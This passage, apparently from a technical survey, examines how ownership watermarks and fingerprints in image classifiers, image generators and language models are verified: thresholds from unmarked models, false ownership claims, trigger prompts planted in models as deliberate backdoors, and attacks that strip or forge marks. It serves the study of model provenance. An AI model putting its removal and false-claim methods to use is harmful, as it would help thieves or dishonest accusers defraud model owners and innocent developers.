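
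Researchers first used smoothing to certify that a fixed classifier gives the same answer when a picture changes slightly. Bansal and colleagues used it to certify against changes to the classifier's parameters instead. A designer could in principle apply the original version to trigger queries. The usual guarantee holds only up to a limit on the total change in pixel values, which suits faint noise. Moving a white square by just three pixels could exceed that limit, because it turns whole strips of the picture from white to background and from background to white.

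The *Cert-LAS* certificate likewise applies only if the authority runs an exact copy of the suspect model and passes the model's pictures to the private classifier unchanged. An owner who can only order pictures from a rival's website cannot rely on the certificate, because the rival may compress or resize each picture before delivering it.

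## Measurements on models that carry no watermark

A certificate can guarantee that a copied model keeps a WSR of 51%, but that rate supports an ownership claim only if unmarked models score much lower. The owner therefore needs to know how unmarked models score before choosing a threshold. A simple calculation gives a first estimate, but measurements often contradict it.

### What guessing predicts

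In the earlier example with 100 queries and ten classes, an unmarked model that guesses independently gets ten matches on average, with a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.1 × 0.9) = 3. The chance of at least 20 matches is about 0.2%. With 1,000 classes, the average is 0.1 matches and the chance of at least two is about 0.5%, roughly the same as the chance of at least 19 with ten classes.

The calculation fails when the answers depend on one another. If an unmarked model puts all unfamiliar pictures in the same class, and the owner expects one class for all 100 queries, the WSR is either 100% or zero. If each of the ten classes is equally likely to be the one such a model uses, the average WSR is still 10%, but one such model in ten scores 100% and passes however high the threshold is set.

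Milder dependence also matters. If r is the correlation between the results of any two queries, n the number of queries and ρ the chance of a match, the standard deviation is

√(n · ρ · (1−ρ) · [1 + (n−1) · r])

With n = 100, ρ = 0.1 and r = 0.1, the standard deviation is 9.9 instead of 3, so twenty matches are only one standard deviation above the average.

Real classifiers assign random noise to some classes far more often than others. Choi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *ChainMarks*, fed ten million pictures of random noise to a CIFAR-10 model. The model assigned 99.6% of them to one class and never predicted five of the ten classes. On CIFAR-100, one class received 94% and 49 classes never appeared. If an owner tests with noise pictures that all have the same expected answer, a model that carries no watermark could have a WSR near zero or near 100%, depending on the class.

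### Thresholds from unmarked models

Lukas and colleagues found that many papers on watermarks give no method for setting a threshold, so they derived thresholds from measurements. For each scheme, they generated 100 trigger sets of 100 queries and tried every set on 30 unmarked CIFAR-10 models and 20 unmarked, publicly available ImageNet models of many different designs. They then modelled the number of matches with a normal distribution and chose the threshold that an unmarked model should exceed only 5% of the time.

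The table gives the thresholds for six schemes. Where the threshold depended on a scheme's settings, it shows the highest one.

| Trigger query | Expected answer | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal picture with a white square ("Content") | One wrong class for all | 7.2% | 0.2% |
| Normal picture with noise | One wrong class for all | 48.7% | 2.3% |
| Picture from an unrelated collection | One class for all | 14.9% | 0.7% |
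| Abstract picture | Random class for each | 15.0% | 0.7% |
| Entangled watermark | One wrong class for all | 5.2% | 16.4% |
| Perturbation query ("Frontier Stitching") | Correct class | 53.3% | 71.6% |

For abstract pictures on CIFAR-10, the threshold is almost exactly the 14.9 matches that guessing predicts (10 + 1.645 × 3). The other thresholds depend on what an unmarked model recognises in the picture. The white-square queries were pictures of cats with "dog" as the expected answer. An unmarked model can usually still recognise the cat, so it labels the picture "dog" less often than guessing predicts. Strong noise hides the cat, and the high threshold suggests that many unmarked models then label the picture "dog".

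The entangled watermark has a higher threshold on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10, although ImageNet has 100 times as many classes. The scheme pairs two classes that the network treats as similar. On ImageNet these were tiger sharks and hammerhead sharks, which unmarked models probably confuse.

Perturbation queries have the highest threshold on both collections because the expected answer is the correct one. Under the rule of Le Merrer and colleagues, 59 matches out of 100 are enough to identify a copy, but on ImageNet that rule could lead to accusations against many innocent models. Lukas and colleagues add that an innocent model can score higher if its developer trained it on perturbed pictures to make it harder to mislead, because it will then answer more perturbation queries correctly.

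On ImageNet, the 0.7% threshold is less than one match in 100 queries, so a single match counts as proof of copying. If unmarked models guessed independently, about 9.5% of them would produce at least one match, nearly twice the intended 5%. The normal distribution is a poor approximation when the expected number of matches is close to zero. An owner would do better to require two matches.

The CIFAR-10 threshold for unrelated pictures may also be too low. These queries all share one expected answer, so their results should rise and fall together and the threshold should be well above the guessing level, but it is almost the same as the threshold for abstract pictures. One likely reason is that the method assumes independent results and uses average scores, which hide this dependence. In Yang and colleagues' tests of DeepTracer, an unmarked CIFAR-10 model gave the expected answer to 18.6%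 of unrelated pictures, so a 14.9% threshold would have wrongly identified it as watermarked. The network design and pictures in those tests differed from those in the survey, so an owner cannot safely take a threshold from another paper, even when the scheme has the same name.

### Stricter standards of proof

With a false-claim rate of 5%, an owner who checks 20 independently built services should expect to accuse one of them wrongly. A court would probably want a much lower rate, but measuring a low rate takes many models. If n unmarked models all pass without a false claim, the highest false-claim rate r that is still plausible at 95% confidence satisfies

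(1 − r)ⁿ = 0.05

For 30 models, r is about 10%. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 models. With fewer models, the owner has to assume a shape for the distribution of scores and extrapolate beyond the measured ones.

Choi and colleagues tested the method of Lukas and colleagues at stricter levels and recorded the WSR that each scheme would need. On CIFAR-10, they could not compute a threshold for the noise and white-square schemes at the strictest levels, because the estimated distribution never reached the required probability. On CIFAR-100, the method failed at strict levels for all four older schemes they tested, and it failed in most cases for noise and white squares. They attribute these failures to the small number of unmarked models. Where they could compute a threshold for noise, it was so high that they consider the scheme impractical if the owner wants a false-claim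 rate below 1%.

The ChainMarks paper instead estimates the chance of a match from the classes that a model gives to random noise. This suits the ChainMarks watermark, whose trigger queries look like noise. The owner generates these queries by applying a hash function repeatedly, starting from a secret key, so that each picture determines the next. The expected answers are the owner's digital signature rewritten as a sequence of class numbers.

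The estimate has two steps:

1. The researchers feed ten million noise pictures to the model and count how often each class appears.
2. They continue until a class appears that was absent from the first ten million answers.

On CIFAR-100, the second step took another 11.5 million pictures on average. The 49 missing classes therefore have a combined probability of about 1 in 11.5 million, whereas simple counting would give zero. The researchers use the class probabilities to calculate how many matches a random trigger set would produce.

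For a CIFAR-10 model with 100 queries, the paper puts the chance of at least 11 matches at 16%, of at least 12 at 0.15%, and of at least 14 at about 2.5 × 10⁻¹². It concludes that 14 matches are enough to prove ownership.

This conclusion is too optimistic. The formula sets the expected number of matches at ten, which is correct only if the expected answers are spread evenly over the ten classes. A model that puts nearly all noise in one class will then match the ten queries that expect that class and few others. But a digital signature produces effectively random labels, so one class may appear eight times and another 15 times. By the binomial formula, a given class appears at least 14 times in about 12% of signatures. If a model without the watermark puts nearly all noise in that class, it will reach 14 matches. An owner could avoid the problem by using each label equally often or by setting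 the threshold well above the count of the most common label.

### Varying the innocent models

Models built by different companies differ in training data and methods, so a threshold has to work for a range of unmarked models. In the DeepTracer paper, Yang and colleagues compared ten watermarks on unmarked models and set a threshold of 20% for their own. The next table gives the WSR on unmarked models for six of the ten.

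| Trigger query | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal picture with a small patch | 10.5% | 9.4% | 1.3% |
| Normal picture with written text | 7.7% | 6.4% | 1.2% |
| Normal picture with noise | 8.9% | 9.5% | 1.1% |
| Picture from an unrelated collection | 1.1% | 18.6% | 1.1% |
| Abstract picture | 12.6% | 9.7% | 0.0% |
| DeepTracer (four small pictures joined) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

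Most values are close to the 10% or 1% expected from guessing. The values for unrelated pictures again vary most, from 1.1% on Fashion-MNIST to 18.6% on CIFAR-10, which is just below a 20% threshold. The value for noise on CIFAR-10 is 9.5%, far below the 48.7% threshold in the survey. The strength of the noise and the choice of expected class could both explain the difference.

DeepTracer's zeros result partly from how the researchers chose the queries. They set the expected class to the one that an unmarked model was least likely to give the joined pictures. They then discarded every query that an unmarked model answered as expected. On CIFAR-10, this second step only lowered the WSR from 0.07% to zero, so the low WSR is probably due mostly to the choice of class.

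Tests on other models are more informative. Yang and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 classifiers in nine ways without the owner's trigger queries:

| Innocent model | WSR |
|---|---|
| Same training data | 0.06% |
| Similar pictures from another collection | 0.87% |
| Training pictures blended in pairs (MixUp) | 0.31% |
| Part of one picture pasted into another (CutMix) | 4.50% |
| Several altered versions of a picture mixed together (AugMix) | 0.04% |
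| Another watermark that combines classes (Composite) | 6.58% |
| Another watermark that combines classes (MEA-Defender) | 5.93% |
| DeepTracer with other source classes and another expected answer | 7.64% |
| DeepTracer with the same source classes and another expected answer | 3.29% |

The scores rise when a model has learned from pictures that resemble the trigger queries. CutMix, an ordinary training technique that a developer might use for reasons unrelated to watermarks, raised the WSR from 0.06% to 4.5%. The model with the highest score carries someone else's DeepTracer watermark. All nine scores are well below 20%, and the researchers got similar results when they repeated the training with different random starting points.

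Testing unmarked models trained in varied ways gives better evidence than testing a single unmarked model, because it includes the ones most likely to trigger a false ownership claim. However, these tests cover only CIFAR-10, and a modest number of models is too few to rule out a false-claim rate of one in a thousand.

### When other patterns work as triggers

Training a model to respond to many versions of the trigger does not affect unmarked models, which never learned the trigger. But other people can then more easily get the owner's chosen answer from the marked model, by accident or on purpose.

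A model trained on only one version of a trigger may also respond to others. In *Towards Faithful XAI Evaluation via Generalization-Limited Backdoor Watermark*, Ya, Li and colleagues (2024) trained a CIFAR-10 model to recognise a white 3 × 3 pixel square in the bottom right corner. They then searched for other patterns that produced the same answer, starting from 1,000 random points. Many of these patterns were far from the corner and worked better than the original square.

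The share of effective patterns that overlapped substantially with the original one was 42%, 19% and 10% for three different search methods. A person with access to the marked model could therefore find a substitute trigger, present it as their own and claim ownership of the model.

Ya and colleagues reduced this problem by searching for substitute patterns during training and teaching the model to give the correct class when they appeared. The shares rose to 100%, 83% and 100%, but accuracy fell from 91.7% to 78.3% on CIFAR-10 and from 97.6% to 93.9% on traffic signs. A larger square of 5 × 5 pixels raised CIFAR-10 accuracy to 87.8%, still about four points lower than with the ordinary watermark.

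The researchers wanted a trigger with a known position so they could test methods that explain a model's decisions. The accuracy loss hardly matters for that purpose, but a company would be unlikely to accept it in a product. The search also used full access to the model, so the results do not show how often customers' pictures would set off the watermark by chance.

### Competing claims to the same model

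In Lee and colleagues' benchmark, the second watermark that the thief added to an extracted copy scored higher than the owner's watermark on nearly half of the models.

Yang and colleagues report a very different result for DeepTracer. In their test, the thief had the owner's training data, used 20% of it to add a false watermark and used the rest as queries for extraction. In the final copies, the owner's watermark had a WSR of 95% to 100% and the thief's had 1% to 11%. The thief's scores are about what guessing would produce, so the false watermark was effectively absent from those copies. A thief who added it after extraction, as in the benchmark, would probably do better.

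Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution*, tested whether a dishonest accuser could claim a model that somebody else had trained independently. Small image changes that mislead one classifier often mislead others. The accuser trains a model on similar data and prepares pictures that several independently trained models all get wrong. The accuser then registers these pictures, with the wrong answers, as a trigger set and waits for other companies to release models.

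For perturbation queries, the fraud is even simpler, because the accuser can register ordinary pictures with their correct labels.

Liu and colleagues compared three ways for a judge to set the threshold. The threshold from unmarked models is the highest score among them. The threshold from copies is the lowest score among models derived from a marked one. The mixed threshold is the average score over both groups. The table gives the results on CIFAR-10 when the accuser's and the innocent developer's models differed in design and training data.

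| Watermark | Threshold from unmarked models | Mixed threshold | Threshold from copies | Innocent model's score on the dishonest trigger set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract pictures | 10% | 29% | 48% | 94% |
| Entangled watermark | 2% | 33% | 64% | 69% |
| Triggers made to look like normal pictures | 23% | 62% | 100% | 94% |
| DAWN (false answers from the live service) | 1% | 39% | 76% | 69% |

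The innocent model exceeded the mixed threshold every time. The researchers write that even thresholds from copies stopped the false claims only when the triggers looked like normal pictures, but DAWN's threshold also stopped them in this setting. Neither threshold is ideal for an honest owner. If the judge requires 100%, a thief can escape by making the copy miss a single query.

On CIFAR-10, an accuser's model with only 75% accuracy was enough to pass the mixed thresholds against an innocent model with 86%. Liu and colleagues also tested Amazon's commercial service Rekognition, without knowing its training data or network design. Rekognition gave the accuser's answer for 68% of the pictures, above both the 42% mixed threshold for abstract pictures and the 59% threshold from copies.

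*FIT-Print* (2025) describes a similar problem for model fingerprints, which identify a model by behaviour it already has rather than behaviour the owner trained into it. In tests of three fingerprinting methods, the false-claim attack made independent models appear about as similar to the accuser's model as reused copies, or more so.

### What a judge can require

A public, dated commitment to the trigger set protects an owner against a thief who searches the stolen model for suitable inputs, because the thief's record will be later than the owner's. It does not stop the accuser in the experiment by Liu and colleagues, who prepares the trigger set before the innocent model exists.

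A judge can train several unmarked models and try the accuser's trigger set on them. If the verification test identifies all of them as stolen, the judge rejects the claim. This check is more useful than a general threshold for the scheme, because the threshold assumes that the accuser made the queries honestly. The accuser might still learn enough about the judge's models to prepare queries that fail on them but succeed on other models. Liu and colleagues therefore suggest limiting the number of disputes an accuser can bring or making each one expensive.

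The judge could choose the trigger set and give it to the owner for training. This would stop the accuser from selecting misleading pictures, but owners would have to involve the judge for every model they release, even if no dispute follows. A cryptographic proof that the owner followed the published procedure is not enough for watermarks, because it cannot show that the owner picked the starting pictures honestly.

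ChainMarks also restricts that choice, because changing any picture in the chain breaks its link to the next. An accuser therefore cannot adjust the pictures until a model gives the desired answers. Choi and colleagues tested an attack that makes such adjustments, and it succeeded against four older schemes but failed against ChainMarks. The accuser can still guess keys and signatures, which is another reason to require many more than 14 matches.

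Lee and colleagues propose asking both parties for an unmarked version of the model, but a thief who has already removed the watermark can provide one, and so can a dishonest accuser who trained a separate model. The request therefore helps in some disputes over a stolen copy, but it gives an innocent developer little protection against a false claim.

Developers can partly protect themselves by training on perturbed pictures. On CIFAR-10, this lowered the innocent model's score on the dishonest trigger set from 94% to 33% and reduced its accuracy by about three points. The 33% score is still above the mixed threshold of 29% for abstract pictures. The same training makes a model more likely to answer perturbation queries correctly, so a developer who uses it to avoid one kind of false claim may become more exposed to another.

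## Tests on image generators and language models

An image classifier returns one label for a trigger query, and the owner checks whether it matches the one on their list. An image generator or a language model returns a picture or several paragraphs, which can differ each time the same request is made, so the owner needs a rule for recognising the watermark in the output. A suspect service can also change both the request before the model receives it and the output before the owner sees it.

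Two kinds of mark need different tests. With a *trigger prompt*, the owner sends the suspect service a secret text request and looks for a particular response, as with a classifier. An *output mark* is a hidden signal in everything a system produces, and the owner reads it from a finished file, often after somebody has edited it.

### Trigger prompts and the ways to alter them

The query types used for pictures have rough equivalents in text.

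| For pictures | For text | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Perturbation | Small changes in spelling or wording | Deleted letters, paraphrase, translation into another language and back |
| Patch or written content | Text added around the prompt | Instructions from the operator, retrieved documents |
| Out-of-distribution picture | A string that ordinary users would not type | Scrambled characters from several alphabets |

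Most of the text added to a query comes from the service. A system prompt is an instruction that the operator places before every conversation, such as "Please act as a teacher". The survey *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (2025) warns that system prompts can stop a trigger from working, and so can passages that the service retrieves from a database and adds to the prompt. Operators add both to improve their service, so a watermark can fail without anyone attacking it.

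Papers on language models usually call trained trigger responses "fingerprints", a word that work on classifiers mostly keeps for untrained behaviour.

### A trigger for image generators

In *SleeperMark*, presented at the CVPR computer vision conference in 2025, the trigger is a short string of symbols placed before an ordinary description. The generator learns to add the same faint pattern to any picture when the trigger is present, and to draw as the original model would otherwise. A separate network reads a 48-bit message from the pattern.

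The owner counts matching bits instead of matching labels. If each bit read from an unmarked picture is like a coin toss, the earlier formula for chance matches applies with ρ = 0.5. To keep the chance of a false match below one in a million, the owner needs at least 41 matches out of 48. The researchers tested the coin-toss assumption on 10,000 photographs and found that each bit averaged close to 0.5, with little correlation between bits. An ownership dispute would involve pictures from other generators, so an owner should also test pictures that unmarked generators produce from the trigger.

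Rewording the description should do little harm because the generator learned the trigger together with many descriptions. Deleting the symbols, however, removes the cue for the generator to add the pattern. The paper's distortions apply to the finished picture and include JPEG compression at quality 50, blur, noise, and shrinking to half size and back, so surviving them does not show whether the watermark would survive a service that strips odd symbols from prompts.

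The watermark also withstood some further training. After generators had trained on a cartoon style for up to 2,000 steps, at least 46 of the 48 bits (95.8%) were correct in sample pictures. The message faded faster when the researchers trained a generator on a few pictures of one subject without a safeguard for the generator's general ability. But after 600 steps that generator only repeated its training pictures, which makes it useless to a thief.

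### A trigger that has to arrive alone

*PathMark* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) watermarks mixture-of-experts language models. In these models, a router sends each token (a word or part of one) to a few of many subnetworks, called experts. After a trigger such as "@@@@", the router of a marked model sends the tokens through experts that the owner has chosen. These experts received 95.5% of the routing probability in a marked model and 6.4% in an unmarked one. Checking the routing requires the model file.

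For an owner who can only send queries, the researchers add a fixed response that the model gives when the prompt contains only the trigger. They train the model on 100 examples of the trigger alone and 200 of the trigger followed by an ordinary question, which the model should answer normally. In 100 trials, the marked model always gave the fixed response and an unmarked model never did.

If a robustness test adds a sentence to this trigger, the model should answer normally and the WSR should fall to about zero. The test would record this as a failure, even though the model did what its designers intended. A fair test checks that the trigger alone produces the mark and that the trigger followed by a question produces a normal answer. Adding the same text does not harm the routing mark, because the owner checks the path of all the tokens that follow the trigger.

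The design may still have trouble with real services, where an operator may put a system prompt before each request. The model then never receives the trigger alone, and the 100 trials do not show what happens in that case. The trials also repeat one trigger, so they show that the model reliably gives one memorised response, whereas a classifier's WSR usually covers 100 different queries. The paper's robustness figures, such as about 95% after 30 passes of further training, measure the routing, not the text response.

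### Two studies of the same triggers

Gloaguen, Staab and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks*, tested two older schemes under altered prompts. Instructional Fingerprinting uses eight prompts with scrambled Chinese, Japanese and Cyrillic characters, and the owner needs one exact match with a secret answer. Scalable Fingerprinting uses 1,024 ordinary requests with unlikely answers. Its threshold is

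m ≥ √((1024 / 2) · ln(1/α)) + 1024 / 3

where m is the number of exact matches and α the tolerated false-claim rate. With α = 0.001, the owner needs 401 matches, or 39%.

In *The Shape of Ownership*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026) repeated the tests on an overlapping set of models. The table compares the two studies on Qwen2.5-3B, a small open language model. Gloaguen and colleagues report an identification rate, the share of five complete checks that succeeded, while Sun, Chen and colleagues report the WSR.

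| Change to the prompt | Instructional, Gloaguen (checks passed) | Instructional, Sun (WSR) | Scalable, Gloaguen (checks passed) | Scalable, Sun (WSR) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 100% | 67% |
| System prompt: acknowledge the question first | 100% | 100% | 0% | 18% |
| System prompt: reason first | 100% | 100% | 0% | 4% |
| System prompt: advertise the company first | 20% | 0% | 0% | 13% |
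| Paraphrase | 100% | 0% | 100% | 11% |
| Translation and back | 40% | 0% | 0% | 23% |

The studies largely agree on the effect of system prompts. A one-sentence system prompt defeated Scalable Fingerprinting, even though that scheme has 128 times as many queries as the other. Both schemes require exact matches, so a model that begins its reply with an advertisement can fail the check even if it then gives the secret answer.

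The two studies reach opposite conclusions about paraphrase. Gloaguen and colleagues asked a language model to "rewrite the following text", whereas Sun and colleagues asked for a rewrite "in natural English". A rewriting model can return a scrambled string unchanged under the first instruction but has to replace it under the second, which probably explains the different results for Instructional Fingerprinting. The instruction matters less for Scalable Fingerprinting, which uses ordinary requests, but Sun and colleagues started from a weaker watermark, with a WSR of 67% before any change. They also translated through French, while Gloaguen and colleagues used Chinese. A claim that a watermark survives paraphrase is therefore hard to interpret unless the study also reports the instruction and the starting WSR.

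### Triggers that depend on meaning

Sun and colleagues also tested two schemes that rely less on exact wording. Chain & Hash gives each of ten questions an answer from a list of 256, and the owner needs two matches. CTCC uses a relation between turns of a conversation, such as a contradiction between two statements. Across three models, Chain & Hash had a WSR of 40% to 50% after paraphrasing. CTCC had 98% to 99%, because a paraphrase that keeps the meaning also keeps a contradiction. The instruction to reason first lowered CTCC to 39% on Qwen2.5-3B, or 37 of 95 queries, which is still above the threshold of 22.

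*EverTracer* (2025) and *CTCC* (2025) describe the same cruder test, which simulates typing errors by deleting 5% or 10% of the characters at random and repeats each setting ten times. In both papers, ProFLingo did badly because its prompts are finely tuned strings in which every character may matter. Instructional Fingerprinting did better, probably because a fixed dialogue template surrounds the secret string and some of the template survives. Such a test also needs to measure how much quality ordinary customers lose.

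Tolerance has a drawback in text as it does in pictures, because similar phrases may set off the watermark by accident. To measure this, *From Construction to Injection* (2025) replaces single words in trigger phrases with each of 5,000 words from ordinary instructions. Its test set also includes normal sentences. A watermark that responds to most near misses would survive typing errors, but customers might also notice it.

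Services can also try to detect the triggers. *Construction-Driven Injection* (2026) considers a filter based on perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a language model. Gloaguen and colleagues instead asked GPT-5 mini to judge which prompts were ownership checks. It caught the scrambled strings but none of the ordinary requests from Scalable Fingerprinting, and it wrongly flagged fewer than 3% of normal prompts. However, the scrambled strings still worked under most system prompts, while the ordinary requests often failed.

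All these tests use general changes. In *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?*, Nasery, Contente and colleagues (2025) instead designed adaptive attacks for ten schemes. The attacks blocked every trigger query for eight of them, with little loss of usefulness to customers. For the other two, 94% and 65% of the queries failed.

### A whole subject as the trigger

Gloaguen and colleagues' own scheme has no secret phrase. The model marks its answers to any prompt in French, so a paraphrased prompt usually still works. The owner still has to question the suspect model, which makes this a trigger test, although the signal resembles an output mark. A secret key and the preceding token divide the vocabulary into "green" and "red" tokens, with a quarter of them green, and the model learns to prefer green ones. If a share g of T tokens is green, the test statistic, leaving out a small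 correction, is

Z = (g − 0.25) / √(0.25 × 0.75 / T)

The owner claims the model if Z exceeds about 3.1, which gives a false-claim rate of one in a thousand. Suppose the model chooses green tokens 25.5% of the time. One answer of 200 tokens gives Z = 0.16, far too low to support a claim, but a thousand such answers together give Z = 5.2. Because evidence accumulates across answers in this way, the scheme passed every check under altered prompts on three models, even when a system prompt told the model to answer only in English.

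Sun and colleagues trained the same scheme on mathematics and got weaker results. On Llama 3.2 3B, it failed under three of four system prompts but survived paraphrase and back-translation of the prompt. Mathematical answers allow less choice of words, and Gloaguen and colleagues warn that such subjects need more queries.

In Sun and colleagues' scheme, PROSE, the model ends its answers to mathematics questions with sentences that have a particular grammatical structure, such as "After combining the amounts, the result comes to 42." An AI judge checks 100 answers for the structure, and the owner needs 22 matches. PROSE passed in all 57 combinations of model and test condition, and unmarked models had no matches. However, the threshold of 22 comes from the mathematics version. In a medical version, unmarked models matched 6 to 10 times in 100, so the researchers' method would give a threshold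 of about 35. Marked medical models scored 94% to 96% before any alteration, so they would still pass.

### Marks in every output

A mark placed in a model's output needs no trigger. Early versions protected models that process pictures, such as those that remove noise. One network hid a mark in each processed picture and another read it. Researchers called these marks "box-free" because reading them requires no access to the model. *Box-Free Model Watermarks Are Prone to Black-Box Removal Attacks* (An, Hua and colleagues, 2024) found that an attacker could remove such marks and keep the quality of the pictures, even without access to the reading network.

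Ordinary editing is a milder test than deliberate removal. Lee and Cho (2026) tested eight marks that hide a signal in the random noise from which a generator builds a picture, and reported the results in *Latent Watermarks Under Generative Editing*. One of the marks, ZoDiac, can also be added to an existing picture by reconstructing suitable noise for it. The researchers edited the marked pictures with five programs that follow text instructions, at four strengths and in five categories, including swapped objects, new backgrounds and changes of style. For each combination of mark, editor and strength, they used 100 picture descriptions with one edit per category.

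The researchers set the thresholds for a false-positive rate of 1%, so the detector should flag one unmarked picture in 100. They measured detection after the edit and again after one further distortion, such as JPEG compression, blur or a change in brightness. The table shows the range across the five editors at their main settings.

| Mark | Detected after editing | Detected after editing and one distortion (mean of seven) |
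|---|---|---|
| Tree-Ring | 63–80% | 36–47% |
| ZoDiac | 99–100% | 82–91% |
| PRC | 99–100% | 80–93% |
| HSTR | 100% | 93–97% |
| HSQR, TAG-WM, T2SMark, Gaussian Shading | 100% | 99% or more |

Seven of the eight watermarks look almost equally good after editing alone, but they differ more after the added distortion or repeated editing. After five successive edits with one program, detection of Tree-Ring fell from 98% to 6%, while five others stayed at 100%.

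A detection rate of 100% can also hide a weakening signal. Lee and Cho therefore measured how far apart the scores of marked and unmarked pictures lie:

d′ = (mean of marked − mean of unmarked) / √((variance of marked + variance of unmarked) / 2)

For the six marks where this measure was informative, one edit left 56% to 70% of the original separation. One of the five programs, FlowEdit with the FLUX generator, changed the pictures least and followed the instructions least closely at the chosen setting, so a mark's survival under its edits is weaker evidence of robustness than survival under a thorough edit.

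The actual false-positive rates varied around the nominal 1% from mark to mark. When the researchers reset the thresholds on 600 unmarked pictures, the combined detection rates changed by at most 4.2 percentage points. In a cross-checked calibration on 500 pictures, the actual false-positive rates averaged 0.8% to 1.2%. The actual rates were therefore close to the nominal rate, at least for pictures like those used to set the thresholds.

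### One secret key and unfamiliar content

*Are AI Watermarks Valid?* (Dao, Wu and colleagues, November 2026) reports much larger gaps. The study tests watermarks on generated text and images, including textGrain from OpenAI and SynthID-Text, which Google uses in Gemini and Anthropic has adapted for Claude. The researchers had to rebuild the textGrain detector from its technical report.

For many of these marks, the advertised false-positive rate is an average over all possible secret keys, but a company picks one key and keeps it. If 90% of keys never flag human writing and the other 10% flag a tenth of it, the average rate is 1%. A company with one of the bad keys would still have a rate of 10%. Dao and colleagues tried 1,000 keys per mark. For textGrain, the average stayed near the advertised 1%, while some keys had much higher rates.

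SynthID-Text's detector sets the threshold for the chosen key from a sample of unmarked text, as the classifier studies did with unmarked models. This works if later texts resemble the sample. On unmarked Python code, every key exceeded the advertised false-positive rate, and the worst key flagged more than 40% of the code. The worst key for Stable Signature, which marks images, also flagged more than 40% of unmarked web page screenshots.

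For marks whose promise holds on average over keys, a stricter threshold helps. Let the detector flag a file only if its p-value, the probability of a signal at least this strong without the mark, is at most α′ × δ. The false-positive rate averaged over keys is then at most α′δ. By Markov's inequality, the share of keys with a rate above α′ is at most

α′δ / α′ = δ

To keep the overall risk at 1%, a company could set both α′ and δ to 0.5%, which means flagging only p-values below 1 in 40,000. It would then detect fewer marked files. The correction does not apply to the SynthID-Text detector described above, whose threshold depends on the sample.

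The same problem could affect the French-language trigger, which also uses one key. If an unmarked model happened to favour that key's green tokens by half a percentage point, a test over 200,000 tokens would flag it as surely as a copy. No ownership check flagged the unmarked models in Gloaguen and colleagues' experiments, but an owner should repeat this control with the key in use.

In *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance*, Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni (2026) tested TrustMark, which adds a message to finished pictures. Its detectors reported some message in 5.9% to 15.3% of unmarked pictures. Finding any message is therefore weak evidence, so an owner should check for the expected one.

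### When an output mark proves copying

An output mark shows which system made or marked a file. It may also show that somebody copied a model, depending on where the signal comes from.

| Source of the mark | Example | If a thief runs the copied model elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| A program that marks finished files | TrustMark | No mark, unless the thief also runs that program |
| The way the service picks words or starting noise | SynthID-Text, Tree-Ring | No mark, unless the thief also uses the owner's procedure and key |
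| The model's own parameters | Stable Signature | The mark appears, unless the thief removes it or replaces the marked part |

In the first two cases, a missing mark does not clear the suspect, because a stolen model would produce unmarked files anyway. Finding a mark does not prove theft either, because the rival may be passing customers' requests on to the owner's service, or the file may have come directly from that service.

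A mark in the parameters is better evidence if the owner requests new outputs from the suspect service and has measured how often unmarked models pass the same test. Even then, the rival may have trained a new model on outputs from the owner's model without having the model file. An and colleagues note that earlier box-free marks could carry over to such models, and Sun and colleagues observed this with PROSE. When 50 of 1,000 training answers from the marked model concerned mathematics, the new model showed the mark in 57 of 100 test answers. This is strong evidence that the new model learned from the marked one, but a licence or a court may treat training on someone's outputs differently from copying their parameters.

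## The same results judged by different rules

Like the two language-model studies that disagreed about paraphrase, two of the main studies of image classifiers seem to contradict each other. Guo and colleagues report that distorting every query and training the model further removes all four types of watermark. Lukas and colleagues report that input transformations often lower the WSR but seldom remove a watermark. The two teams used different transformations, but much of the disagreement comes from their different rules for counting an attack as a success.

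Other work on ownership has the same difficulty. *Membership is Ownership* (2026), a paper on image generators, points out that verification methods are hard to compare because each uses its own statistical test, operating point and number of samples. It therefore compares earlier methods by the burden they place on the owner instead of by a single effectiveness score.

Guo and colleagues published the accuracy and the WSR for every combination of attack and query type, so their results can be judged by another team's rules. The re-scored results below are new calculations from those figures and appear in neither paper. Guo and colleagues rounded their figures to whole percentages, which could affect the re-scored result when an attack is close to a limit.

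### How much accuracy an attack may cost

Guo and colleagues set no limit on how much an attack may reduce a model's accuracy. Lukas and colleagues and Lee and colleagues both set a limit of five points, and the table shows how many of Guo and colleagues' results would still count under it. Each test combines one attack with one type of query, and a claim fails if the WSR does not exceed the threshold set by Guo and colleagues. PST is Guo and colleagues' geometric distortion, and ST is the version without filtering.

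| Attack | Tests | Claim fails | Claim fails and accuracy loss is at most 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five borrowed transformations, CIFAR-10 | 20 | 10 | 0 |
| Five borrowed transformations, CIFAR-100 | 20 | 11 | 0 |
| PST and ST, CIFAR-10 | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| PST and ST, CIFAR-100 | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| PST with further training, both collections | 16 | 16 | 15 |

With the limit, attacks that only alter the queries succeed in two of 56 cases instead of 35. This is close to what Lukas and colleagues found. The limit makes almost no difference to PST with further training.

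The borrowed transformations cause losses of 25 to 47 points on CIFAR-10 and 30 to 60 on CIFAR-100, so even a limit of 20 points would exclude them all. PST alone causes a loss of 8 to 10 points on CIFAR-10, and a limit of ten points would raise the number of successes from two to 11. Six of the 17 successes in the last column have a listed loss of five points. Because of rounding, the true loss in these six tests could be between four and six points.

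Excluding an attack does not show that the watermark would survive a milder version of it. Guo and colleagues published results for only one strength of each borrowed transformation, and they deliberately chose a harsh one. A weaker blur might have defeated OOD queries with much less harm to the model's performance.

Lukas and colleagues tried several strengths, but some were very mild. Their Gaussian blur had a standard deviation of 0.1 to 0.3. If the unit is pixels, as is usual, each pixel keeps about 98% of its own value even at the strongest setting. The blur in the other study was strong enough to cut accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 26 to 38 points, so the two results for "Gaussian blur" come from very different amounts of blurring.

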